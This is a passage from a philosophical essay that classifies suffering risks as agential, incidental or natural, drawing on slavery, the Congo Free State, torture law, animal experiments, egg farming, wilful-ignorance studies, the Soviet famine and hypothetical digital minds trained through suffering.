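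Picking too much was also dangerous, because a worker who went ten or twenty pounds over the quota would probably face a higher one the next day. The Searchable Museum's *A Punishing System* and the historian Edward Baptist's guest post for The Junto, *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), describe the same practice. Baptist limits the claim to plantations away from the coast, because long-established communities in the coastal lowcountry had resisted increases in their work.

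Henry Watson, another man who had been enslaved, wrote in 1848 that overseers gave people one lash for each pound of cotton they fell short. An essay from the 1619 Project, excerpted in the Pulitzer Center's *Evaluating The 1619 Project's Claims* (2022), quotes Watson and concludes that plantation violence was "neither arbitrary nor gratuitous". Many overseers needed their superiors' permission to whip people.

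Overseers relied on the pain of whipping to make slaves pick faster, since a picker who could not feel the lash would have had little reason to hurry. They also relied on the fear of it. Northup writes that however tired a slave was, he never took his basket to the weighing without fear. Even on a day when everyone met the quota and the overseer whipped nobody, he had still used fear to get the cotton picked, and fear is a form of suffering. DiGiovanni's exception therefore has to include the dread of punishment, which people who worked under a quota felt every day.

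The workers' exhaustion, by contrast, was a side effect. Northup and the others picked until it was too dark to see, and often until the middle of the night when the moon was full, but an owner whose workers never tired would have sold at least as much cotton. DiGiovanni's description therefore fits their exhaustion well.

Planters' written instructions also suggest they thought of whipping as a tool. According to the textbook section *Making Historical Arguments*, from Macmillan, the instructions often limited how many strokes an overseer could give, to 15 on some plantations and to 50 or 100 on others. A limit makes sense if the owner wants an obedient worker who can still pick cotton the next morning, but less sense if he wants pain for its own sake. The instructions don't show how often overseers whipped people, though, and owners were free to ignore their own rules. Northup's owner Edwin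 Epps used whipping as a tool when the cotton was weighed, but when drunk he also lashed people around the yard because he liked to hear them scream.

Historians disagree about whether this cruelty made the plantations more productive. Baptist, quoted in *Baptism by Blood Cotton* (Pseudoerasmus, 2014), argues that slaveholders measured output "to calibrate torture" and so forced people to invent faster ways of picking. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, but they attribute the increase mainly to new varieties of cotton. The dispute doesn't change what slaveholders intended, because a planter who whipped people to get more cotton was using their pain as a means even if the gains came from better seed.

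### Rubber in the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. His officials and the companies that held concessions from him made villagers collect quotas of wild rubber. Soldiers and armed guards whipped people who fell short, burned villages and killed their inhabitants.

They also took women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber. Here the suffering put pressure on someone other than the victim, so Bennett's problem about the terror bomber applies. The men only had to *believe* the women were suffering. A company could in principle have kept its hostages in comfort and lied about it, but neglecting them was cheaper and more convincing.

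The regime became notorious for severed hands. Officers suspected soldiers of wasting ammunition on hunting, so they demanded a hand for each cartridge fired. Some soldiers cut hands off living people to make up the number when they had shot game or missed. Under the removal test, the victim's agony was, surprisingly, a side effect of accounting for cartridges, because the officer wanted a hand as proof and one from a corpse would have satisfied him. But if a soldier mutilated someone to terrify the rest of the village, the suffering was part of his method.

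Estimates of the population decline range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Killing, epidemics, famine, displacement and falling birth rates all contributed. Much of this loss did not benefit the companies, which needed villagers to collect rubber. A regime known for deliberate atrocities may therefore have caused most of its deaths incidentally, so neither "agential" nor "incidental" accurately describes the whole of it.

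### Torture for a purpose

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, does not excuse an interrogator who says he intended only to get information, not to cause pain. Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts "for such purposes as" getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for reasons of discrimination. A public official must take part or at least acquiesce.

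Wanting a confession is therefore part of what makes an act torture. The purpose can also concern "a third person", so the definition covers hurting a hostage to make her husband work. The definition matches the middle reading of intent, on which people intend the suffering they use as a means.

The convention is less clear about a guard who hurts prisoners only because he enjoys it. Enjoyment isn't on the list of purposes, although "such purposes as" implies that the list is incomplete. The guard will often be intimidating the prisoners as well.

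Article 1 also excludes pain that is only "inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". This exclusion would normally cover the loneliness of an ordinary prison sentence, even when the state foresees it. Kolber argues that states must justify such harms, and his argument about punishment can be right even if the harms are not torture.

The US statute against torture requires a specific intent to cause severe pain. In August 2002, a Justice Department memo read this requirement narrowly, arguing that the pain had to be the torturer's "precise objective" and that knowing it would happen was not enough. If "objective" means an ultimate goal, this would excuse almost anyone who tortured for information. The department later withdrew the memo, and its replacement stated that a motive such as protecting national security does not affect whether someone had the required intent.

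### Experiments that need distress

Scientists may also need their subjects to suffer, though for purposes most people would approve of. In 1967, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to stop them. The researchers later put all the dogs, along with eight that had received no shocks, in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Seligman called this *learned helplessness* and used it to study depression.

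If the shocks had not hurt, the dogs would have had no reason to escape, and the researchers could not have seen them give up. The pain was therefore a means, even though Seligman had no wish to torment dogs and hoped to help people with depression.

Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys are harder to classify. In the 1960s he raised infants in total isolation for up to a year to learn how they develop without company, and those isolated longest could barely interact with other monkeys afterwards. Their distress was a finding, but the experiment didn't require it, since a monkey that grew up alone and content would have been an interesting result too. But Harlow later worked with Stephen Suomi to produce depression in young monkeys by confining them for weeks in a steel chamber he called the "pit of despair", and that work would have failed if the monkeys had stayed content.

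Laboratories have also tested chemicals by putting them in rabbits' eyes and scoring the damage. This can be very painful, but the score doesn't depend on the rabbit's pain. Since 2012, the international guideline for the test has called for anaesthetics and painkillers. The learned helplessness experiment could not be changed in this way, because a painkiller strong enough to prevent the dogs' pain would also spoil the results.

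Baumann classes harmful research as an incidental s-risk. On a vast enough scale, the eye test would fit that class, but Seligman's experiment would be an agential s-risk.

### Simulated minds and training signals

Detailed simulations raise the same problem. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of alien life to predict what other civilisations will be like. Generations of simulated animals might suffer from hunger and predators. The people running the simulation might leave this suffering in to keep the simulation accurate, or to save time and effort.

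These two reasons lead to different classifications. If the animals' pain has no effect on the prediction and nobody bothers to remove it, the pain is a side effect. If accuracy depends on the pain, the classification is less obvious. The researchers need a simulated gazelle to limp, hide and learn as an injured gazelle would, but they don't need it to feel anything if something without feelings could behave the same way. Philosophers of mind dispute whether that is possible, so the class of the s-risk may depend on the answer.

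Sometimes the purpose would be to study the feeling itself. A ruler might simulate a rival under threat to learn how much fear would make him yield. The simulation would be useless to the ruler if the simulated rival stayed calm.

Baumann also worries about artificial learners that might feel their negative training signals. In an ordinary learning program, such a signal is just a number that makes the program less likely to repeat what it did. Sometimes a designer can avoid negative numbers for free. Suppose a program runs for ever, gets 0 for a good step and −1 for a bad one, and values each later step at 90 percent of the one before. Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every strategy by

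1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A strategy worth −2 is then worth 8, and one worth −5 is worth 5. The first is still better by 3, so the best behaviour stays the same even though the program never receives a negative signal.

Adding a constant to remove negative rewards doesn't always work. If a program loses 1 point for each step it takes to get out of a maze, the penalty trains it to get out quickly, and adding 1 to each step's score removes that incentive. No one knows whether suffering in a learner would depend on the sign of the number. It might depend on doing worse than expected, in which case a program used to getting 1 could suffer as much from a 0 as it once did from a −1.

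It is easier to see how suffering itself could be used to train a human-like mind. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the company repeatedly causes her stress, anxiety or fear when she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to test whether she keeps her approved goals when miserable.

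The fear and the grief are both means to an end. If Emma were calm, she would have less reason to avoid the unwanted thoughts, and her behaviour would not show the company what she does when desperate. But Emma also spends much of her early training in confused, dreamlike states, and any suffering in them is a side effect, because her confusion is no use to anyone.

Bradley and Saad's story of Emma illustrates how quickly such suffering could grow, though they don't offer it as a prediction. In one stage of training, Emma experiences about 10 million years in less than two years of ordinary time. Copies of her then experience about 10 billion more years in further tests. That is more than a year for every person now on Earth, though Emma and her copies would not suffer all the time.

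The company could look for a painless method. Bradley and Saad suggest monitoring Emma for brain states associated with pain in humans and keeping her out of them. However, much of her training puts her in states no human has been in, so nobody could be sure what those states felt like. Disabling her capacity for pain from the start would probably impair her in other ways. The company also has more to gain from hiding signs of suffering than from preventing it.

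Another option is to create a mind that is glad to do its job. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the Sun to collect data because its makers gave it that desire. Bradley and Saad reply that the company can only give Emma the right desires by training her, and that the training hurts her.

### Using people and removing them

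Within direct agency, Quinn distinguishes *opportunistic* agents, who benefit from involving their victims in a plan, from *eliminative* agents, who want to remove an obstacle that the victims present. Seligman needed his dogs for the experiment and a planter needed someone to pick the cotton, so both were opportunistic. Bell was eliminative and would have been delighted to find the fortress empty.

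Both kinds of agent can rely on suffering, and both can cause it as a side effect.

| | The suffering does the work | The suffering accompanies what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Using people | Whipping pickers who bring in too little cotton | Making pickers work until they are exhausted |
| Removing people | Tormenting villagers until they abandon their land | Shooting guards who block a road, some of whom die slowly |

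Philosophers mostly discuss the distinction in connection with killing. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants*, calls it the "standard line" that eliminative killing is easier to justify. On this view, someone may be allowed to kill an innocent person who is about to crush them, but not to use an innocent bystander as a shield.

Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, argues that there is no reason to think opportunistic killing is worse in general. Ross mentions a standard difficulty for the opposing view, a case where someone running from a maniac can escape only by pushing a bystander off a bridge. The bystander is just an obstacle, yet pushing him seems plainly wrong. Jonathan Quong, who defends the distinction, replies that the runner would be using the space the bystander is entitled to occupy. Ross doubts that people's rights over their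 own bodies extend to the space around them.

Whichever side is right about justification, large and lasting suffering seems more likely to come from using victims than from removing them. People who use their victims have a reason to keep them alive and to acquire more. Slaveholders bought people and profited when those people had children, and someone who runs simulations could create millions of new minds. People who want to remove their victims may cause terrible suffering, especially if they choose torment over killing, but they have fewer victims left as they succeed and don't need more.

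Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects to Quinn's explanation of why direct agency is worse. She argues that someone can regard other people as available for his purposes and still act rightly. In one example, a surgeon would gladly cut up a healthy patient to save five others, but refrains because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. He is right not to operate, despite his reason. Reibetanz suggests that this attitude may be a better test of someone's character than of their actions. That makes it more useful for predicting s-risks, since the surgeon might well operate once his colleague retires.

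### How much pain a tool needs

People who are cruel for a purpose resemble those who cause suffering incidentally in one way and sadists in another. Suppose the jailer from the earlier example values the signature at 10, and the chance of getting it rises with the pain he inflicts, up to a point. The table shows what each amount of pain is worth to him if he dislikes the pain itself (−1 per unit), is indifferent to it (0), or values it for its own sake (1 per unit).

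| Units of pain | Chance of a signature | Reluctant jailer | Indifferent jailer | Sadistic jailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

The reluctant jailer stops at 2 units. The indifferent one has a reason to go up to 3 but no further, and the sadist would continue past 4. If someone found a painless trick that got the signature 55 percent of the time, it would be worth 5.5 to each of them. The reluctant jailer would switch at once, the indifferent one would not mind either way, and the sadist would refuse.

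A jailer who uses pain only as a tool is therefore willing to give it up, as a farmer would be if painless farming were just as profitable. Unlike the farmer, until he has a substitute, he wants the pain to work. If prisoners learned to bear twice as much, the indifferent jailer would raise the pain to 6 units. If the painless substitute cost anything to develop, he would have no reason to pay for it.

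## Indifference, recklessness, negligence and failure to help

Writers on s-risks disagree about how to classify agents who are indifferent to the suffering they cause. Such an agent may use pain as a tool, as a jailer might, or let it happen as a by-product, as a farmer might. Baumann puts indifferent agents under incidental s-risks. 80,000 Hours takes its three classes from the organisation Baumann works for, but lists "indifference to other groups" alongside hatred as a reason why a powerful actor might harm others intentionally.

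Baumann's choice makes sense because an indifferent farmer would lose nothing if his animals stopped feeling pain. By the removal test, their suffering is a side effect. 80,000 Hours seems to agree about farming. Its profile counts other species among the groups people might be indifferent to, yet gives factory farming as an example of an incidental s-risk.

The case for the other choice is that indifferent people lack what stops most of us from hurting others for gain. Evans felt nothing about the town's hunger, so he found it easy to threaten the town with starvation, and when he burned the crops he starved it on purpose. Indifference can lead to agential s-risks in this way.

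Both arguments are sound, because indifference is an attitude and doesn't determine what part the suffering plays in a plan. If we learned that some future ruler would care nothing for artificial minds, we would still need to know whether the minds' suffering would be useful to the ruler before we could tell which kind of s-risk to expect.

### Four grades of fault

People can cause the same death in very different states of mind, so criminal courts have long needed finer distinctions than "intentional" and "unintentional". The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, has four grades of fault. The table applies them to a company that runs a trillion simulated minds.

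| Grade | State of mind about the harm | S-risk at this grade | Class on the middle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's "conscious object" | The company torments simulated copies of its critics to punish them | Agential |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is "practically certain" | The company knows its simulated workers are miserable, but wants only their work | Incidental |
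| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Scientists warn the company that the workers may be able to suffer, and it runs them anyway | Incidental |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk, but ought to be aware of it | Nobody at the company ever wonders whether the workers can feel anything | Incidental |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A company that took every sensible precaution, and whose workers suffered for reasons nobody could have discovered, would not be at fault, but the s-risk would still be incidental. Those who cause incidental s-risks therefore range from people who know exactly what they are doing to people who are blameless.

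The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", though English judges define intent differently. The Code's definition fits the middle reading of intent, as long as a person's object includes their chosen means as well as their ends.

In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had killed his baby son by throwing him onto something hard in a fit of temper. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find that he intended serious injury if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. It confirmed that a jury may find intention if the person foresaw the harm as a virtual certainty.

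English judges had taken decades to settle on this rule. In an earlier case, a woman burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. The Law Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the three in the majority each applied a different test. One required her to have known that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it.

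Virtual certainty is a demanding standard. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading opinion in *Woollin*, accepted that it might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, since the terrorist could not have been virtually certain of that death. He thought this tolerable because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has a similar rule. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, notes that the article does not include recklessness or gross negligence. Lawyers have disagreed about whether it covers people who see a serious risk and accept it, a state of mind known in many legal systems as *dolus eventualis*. The legal scholar Mohamed Badar discusses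 a pre-trial decision that separated such cases by how likely the harm was. He also quotes fellow scholar Kai Ambos's view that Article 30 may cover stricter versions of the concept, which require awareness or certainty of the consequence.

If we used these rules to classify s-risks, the company that knows its workers are miserable would cause an incidental s-risk under the American rule and an agential one under the other two. Lord Steyn cautioned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law. A court choosing a punishment may reasonably treat someone who knowingly kills like someone who sets out to kill. But to predict what the company will do next, we need to know whether it has any use for the misery, and the wide reading of intent puts both cases in the same category.

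The legal grades also cope badly with small chances of enormous harm. If the company thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its trillion workers can suffer, the expected number of suffering workers is

0.001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,000.

No court would hold that the company intended a result it thought so unlikely. A lawyer could also argue that a 0.1 percent risk isn't "substantial", but the Code sets no numerical threshold and refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk. A tiny risk could reasonably count as substantial when the expected number of minds harmed is a billion.

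Comparing people with a law-abiding person causes a different problem, because harmful conduct can be normal. If every company runs simulated workers without checking whether they suffer, none of them departs from normal conduct. Factory farmers are in much the same position today, since most of what they do is legal and common.

### Three egg farmers and the price of avoidance

People can cause incidental suffering because they don't care about it, because they care but won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it, or because they don't know about it. Baumann's definition mentions only the first two, but the third must count too, since people who don't know about the suffering are not trying to hurt anyone.

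Suppose three farmers, Ford, Grant and Hill, keep hens in cages, and the hens suffer. Ford knows this and doesn't care. Grant knows and regrets it, but thinks better housing costs too much. Hill sincerely believes that hens feel nothing, and would be horrified to learn otherwise.

The *price of avoidance* is the most an agent would give up to reach the same goal without the suffering. Ford's is zero. Suppose Grant's is 10 cents per dozen eggs, and Hill's would be 50 cents if she believed her hens suffered. The table shows how they would react to a painless way of producing the same eggs.

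| Farmer | It costs nothing extra | It costs 8 cents more per dozen | It costs 36 cents more per dozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Doesn't mind either way | Refuses | Refuses |
| Grant | Switches | Switches | Refuses |
| Hill, while she thinks hens feel nothing | Doesn't mind either way | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hill, once she knows that they suffer | Switches | Switches | Switches |

Hill makes the same choices as Ford until someone shows her the evidence. An observer who saw only what the two farmers bought and sold might conclude that she was callous.

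The figure of 36 cents comes from a real comparison. In 2015 the agricultural economists William Matthews and Daniel Sumner published a study of different housing systems on a commercial egg farm in the United States. Eggs from an aviary, in which hens can walk about, perch and lay in nests, cost 36 percent more to produce than eggs from conventional cages. If eggs from caged hens cost $1 a dozen to produce, the difference is 36 cents. A hen lays about 25 dozen eggs a year, so moving her from a cage to an aviary costs

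25 × $0.36 = $9 a year.

Grant would pay only $2.50.

The United States has about 300 million laying hens, and roughly half live in cages. Moving 150 million hens to aviaries would cost about $1.35 billion a year, or $4 for each American. Most people could afford this, though a market may not let them act on what they would be willing to pay.

Painless eggs would cost more, because hens in aviaries still break bones and catch diseases, and farmers still send them to slaughter. Laying hens are also a small share of farmed animals. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion in 2020 and at least 10 billion a year since 1970. More recent counts based on UN Food and Agriculture Organization data exceed 80 billion a year, and about nine in ten of these animals are chickens. We can infer little from the $9 estimate about what it would cost to spare the rest.

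We can't always tell from the price of avoidance whether someone causes suffering on purpose. Two of the generals who burned the crops, Ames and Bell, would each have given up 1 unit of utility to reach the same goal without the hunger, although Bell was using the hunger and Ames wasn't. Evans and Ford would have given up nothing. Cole's price was −6, so someone would have had to compensate him for the loss of the garrison's suffering. A negative price shows that the agent wants suffering for its own sake, but if the price is zero or more, the suffering could be either a means or a side effect.

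It does help predict when incidental suffering will happen. DiGiovanni considers a future civilisation that forces vast numbers of digital minds to do its computing, and notes that nobody knows how hard it would be to design such minds to suffer little or not at all. If it were very easy, this s-risk would be unlikely, but if it were difficult, some agents might not have enough reason to try. A civilisation of people like Grant would avoid the suffering if that took little enough effort, whereas a civilisation of people like Ford would not make even a trivial effort.

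### Choosing not to know

Hill's ignorance is innocent, but some people stay ignorant on purpose. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) reports an experiment in which people could avoid finding out whether their choices hurt someone else. One player chose between option A, which gave the chooser $6 and another player $1, and option B, which gave them $5 each. When choosers could see all the payoffs, 74 percent gave up a dollar and chose B.

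In another version, choosers saw only their own payoffs. The other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between the options, in which case option A was better for both players. Choosers could click a button to find out which, for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 percent never clicked it. When the payoffs were the same as before, only 37 percent chose the fair option.

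Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, break this figure down. Three quarters of the people who clicked and found that option A would hurt the other player chose B, while none of those who remained ignorant did. The people who looked were about as generous as people who weren't given the option of not knowing, so the fall in generosity came from those who didn't look.

But clicking a button takes a little effort, and people may feel less responsible for failing to act than for acting. Larson and Capra addressed both problems by giving each chooser two folders, one that revealed the other player's payoffs and one that didn't. Everyone had to open one of them, and the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. The effect was even larger. The share who chose the fair option fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, and 53 percent chose not to know. However, only 27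 of the 54 students had a decision to make.

Later research confirms that many people behave like this, though the average effect on generosity is smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

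In the 14 studies of the original game that Grossman and Hua compared, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Ignorance is most common when it is the default, less common when people have to choose actively, and least common when they have to opt out of seeing the information. Some studies, including ones in Norway, have found no effect.

People sometimes ignore information because they aren't paying attention, rather than to excuse their own selfishness. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 22.5 percent of participants ignored information when dividing money between themselves and a charity. Almost as many, 20.4 percent, did so when the decision didn't affect their own earnings and they only had to weigh fairness against efficiency. Even without such a conflict, 13.5 percent ignored it. Selfish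 excuses therefore explain only a small part of the ignorance, at least in this study.

Yet in Serra Garcia and Szech (2019), some people gave up money to avoid finding out whether they were turning down a donation. Demand for ignorance dropped by about 50 percent once finding out brought a small financial advantage.

Some people choose not to learn how farm animals are treated. *Willful Ignorance* (Lusk, 2017) describes an online survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma by Lusk, Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood. About a third admitted to being wilfully ignorant about pork production. A third also chose to look at a blank screen instead of a picture of how farmers house pregnant pigs, partly to avoid guilt. Sunstein (2025), in *Deliberate Ignorance and Animal Welfare*, adds that people may expect the information to force unwelcome changes in how they live.

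Some of these people do care. Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance* summarises a Dutch study of meat eaters that separated people who don't care from people who care but choose to ignore the issue. The Dutch researchers thought that earlier work had often overestimated the number of indifferent consumers. About 27 percent of their participants ignored information about meat production despite being concerned about human responsibility, according to *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*

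If so, telling people about animal suffering should change what they eat, and it does for a while. Epperson (2021), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports an experiment with Andreas Gerster in which about 30 percent of participants preferred not to learn how animals live on intensive farms. Participants who received the information became about 12 percentage points less likely to choose meat in the laboratory and 6 to 9 points less likely in university canteens. There was some evidence that those who wanted to avoid the information reacted most strongly. The published version, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, confirms this but finds that their response vanished within two weeks.

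A person who avoids the truth may therefore be more like Grant than Ford. The amount Grant would pay also depends on how much he has to see. He might pay 10 cents a dozen on the day he walks through the barn, and nothing once he has hired someone else to walk through it.

A side effect remains a side effect even when the person causing it chooses not to find out about it. In the experiment, choosers who stayed ignorant did so on purpose, as a means of easing their conscience, but they would have lost nothing if the other player had received $5 whatever happened. On the middle reading, the harm to the other player is therefore still incidental.

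The law limits how much people can gain by this. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. A meat company that shreds its vets' reports unread because it can guess what is in them would probably count as knowing what they say. The choosers in the experiment faced a chance of one half, which is hardly a high probability, so their state of mind was closer to recklessness.

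### How people judge side effects

Ordinary judgements of intent follow a different pattern. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. He knows it will also harm the environment and doesn't care. Other people read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment and the chairman didn't care about helping it.

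In both stories, the chairman wants only the profit. But according to *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, about 82 percent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

Other researchers have found the same effect in different cultures and age groups. FORRT's database entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* lists two successful replications from 2018. The larger one, Many Labs 2, found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two stories, compared with 1.45 in the original study.

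At least one study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the effect. In it, 416 Iranian students each read one of 16 new stories, half about harm and half about help. Only 26 students read each story, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference, though probably not one as large as Knobe's. The effect may depend on the details of the story more than most earlier work suggested.

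Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about what the effect means. The everyday concept of intentional action may include a moral element, so that knowingly causing a bad side effect is intentional in the ordinary sense. Or people may call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman, and "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse.

Either way, the chairman knows about the harm and is indifferent to it, and Baumann and 80,000 Hours classify such agents differently. Most people would side with 80,000 Hours if they heard only the harmful version of his story, and with Baumann if they heard only the helpful one.

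Reversing the side effect guards against this. If a factory farm's cheapest cages happened to make the hens happy, and Ford bought them only for the price, few people would say that he made the hens happy on purpose. If his motives and knowledge are otherwise the same in the real case, where the cages make the hens miserable, he doesn't do that on purpose either, at least in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. He may still deserve blame for harm he doesn't intend.

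### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

Even historians who agree on most of the facts can disagree about intent. Between five and nine million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, including several million in Ukraine. Joseph Stalin's government had forced peasants onto collective farms and demanded large amounts of grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. It kept exporting some grain while people starved. Officials blacklisted villages that delivered too little and cut off their supplies of manufactured goods. In January 1933 the government stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine and the nearby Kuban region to look for food. But it had also lowered its grain demands several times, and it sent some food and seed to the starving regions.

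In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), Robert Conquest presented the Soviet famine of 1932–33 as an assault on the peasantry, and on Ukrainians in particular. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who worked extensively in the Soviet archives, disagreed in *The Years of Hunger* (2004). They held Stalin responsible for ruthless policies that helped cause the famine, but argued that the leadership neither expected nor wanted it.

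Conquest later told Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not think Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented it once it was imminent, but had put other Soviet interests ahead of feeding the starving. On this account, Stalin was willing to give up too little to avoid the famine.

The economist Michael Ellman objected in 2007 that Davies and Wheatcroft used too narrow an idea of intent. On the wide reading, which Ellman argued lawyers would normally use, someone who exports grain to buy machinery, knowing for certain that peasants will starve as a result, starves them intentionally. Ellman and his opponents could agree on everything Stalin knew and wanted and still disagree about whether he intended the deaths.

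The facts are also disputed. In *Red Famine* (2017), Anne Applebaum argues that Stalin used the crisis to crush resistance in Ukraine. If she is right, the hunger was a means to that end, at least from the autumn of 1932. The ban on leaving can support her view, since it trapped starving people where there was no food, but it can also support the view that officials were mainly trying to keep workers on the farms and stop disorder from spreading.

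The removal test may give different answers for different policies. If peasants could have lived without eating, the government would have collected its grain more easily, so the hunger caused by the collections looks like a side effect. But a blacklist meant to frighten the next village into handing over its grain would have failed if nobody had feared hunger. Judging "the famine" as a whole can hide this difference, just as judging the Congo Free State as a whole would.

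New documents could show what Stalin hoped to achieve by the travel ban, but not whether knowingly letting people starve in order to buy machinery counts as intending their deaths. That depends on how one defines intent, which also makes it harder to count how many deaths in history were intentional.

### Leaving suffering alone

Stalin's government had helped cause the hunger it failed to relieve, but people can also fail to relieve suffering they did nothing to cause. Baumann would call it an incidental s-risk if human settlers spread wild animals to other planets, and a natural one if such animals already lived there and nobody helped them. In a note to the essay, he admits that "risk" may be the wrong word for suffering that already exists, and explains that he means the risk that we won't do what we could to reduce it.

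A natural s-risk can therefore involve agents who know about the suffering and are able to stop it. DiGiovanni gives three reasons why they might not. They might be indifferent, care but put other goals first, or think that trying to help could accidentally make things worse. The first two reasons would also be Ford's and Grant's. The third is a lack of knowledge, like Hill's, but Hill didn't know there was a problem, while these agents don't know how to solve it.

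People can already help wild animals in some ways, such as with vaccines and contraception, and better forecasting would make it easier to tell whether a larger effort would backfire. It is less clear whether future people would make that effort. DiGiovanni suggests that people may feel no responsibility for suffering they didn't cause. But if people disregard wild animals mostly because they feel unable to help them, concern should grow as technology improves.

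The law makes a similar distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, failing to act is an offence only if the law defining the offence expressly covers the failure or the person had a legal duty to act. A father who lets his baby starve is guilty, but a stranger who walks past a drowning man usually isn't. People who create a danger often have a duty to deal with it, so by analogy settlers would have more of a duty to animals they brought to a planet than to animals they found there.

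But a failure to help can also be deliberate cruelty. A ruler might be able to end all the suffering on a wild planet by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything, but choose not to because he enjoys watching the animals die. By the removal test, he wants their suffering as an end. It would be odd to call this a natural s-risk, since the suffering continues only because he wants it to. It makes more sense to call it agential from the moment he decides not to press the button, even though he did not start the suffering.

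A nature lover who refuses to press the button is harder to classify. DiGiovanni points out that many people value undisturbed nature for its own sake, and might spread wildlife to new planets and think the extra suffering worth it. The suffering is a side effect if they would be just as happy with a forest in which foxes hunted rabbits and the rabbits felt nothing. But if they think a forest without pain would not be truly wild, the pain is part of what they want to preserve, and spreading it would be an agential s-risk, even if they felt no malice towards the rabbits.

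The line between incidental and natural s-risks also becomes harder to draw as time passes. Suppose settlers stock a planet with rabbits and foxes, and a nearby planet already has very similar animals. Ten thousand years later, the settlers' descendants could help the animals on both planets at the same cost, but decide it is too expensive. The suffering and their reasons for not helping are the same on both planets, but the suffering is incidental on the planet their ancestors stocked and natural on the other.

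## Whose intention counts

The generals, jailers and farmers each had their own plan, so one can apply the removal test to each separately. But most s-risks would probably involve many people, and perhaps machines, with different plans.

DiGiovanni's definitions of agential and incidental s-risks each refer to what "some" agent does, so a single event can meet both definitions if it involves more than one agent. Baumann refers to "the agent or agents" behind an incidental s-risk, but doesn't explain how to classify a case where those agents want different things.

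### A cruel order and the people who carry it out

Suppose a dictator, Ives, hates a minority and orders his camps to keep its members hungry. Jarvis runs one of the camps and wants a promotion. Kemp, a clerk in the capital, signs the orders for half rations because that is his job. Neither Jarvis nor Kemp has anything against the prisoners.

If the prisoners could live on half rations without feeling hungry, Ives would lose what he wanted, so their hunger is his end. Kemp would draw the same salary, so their hunger is a side effect for him. He is in much the same position as Anscombe's man at the pump, who is only doing his usual job.

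Whether Jarvis intends the hunger depends on how Ives decides whom to promote. If Ives only reads the ration records, Jarvis needs low figures and has no use for the hunger itself. If Ives tours the camps and promotes the governor whose prisoners are most miserable, Jarvis needs his prisoners to be miserable, or at least to look it. Their misery is then a means to his promotion. An official who isn't cruel can therefore cause suffering on purpose because a cruel superior rewards it.

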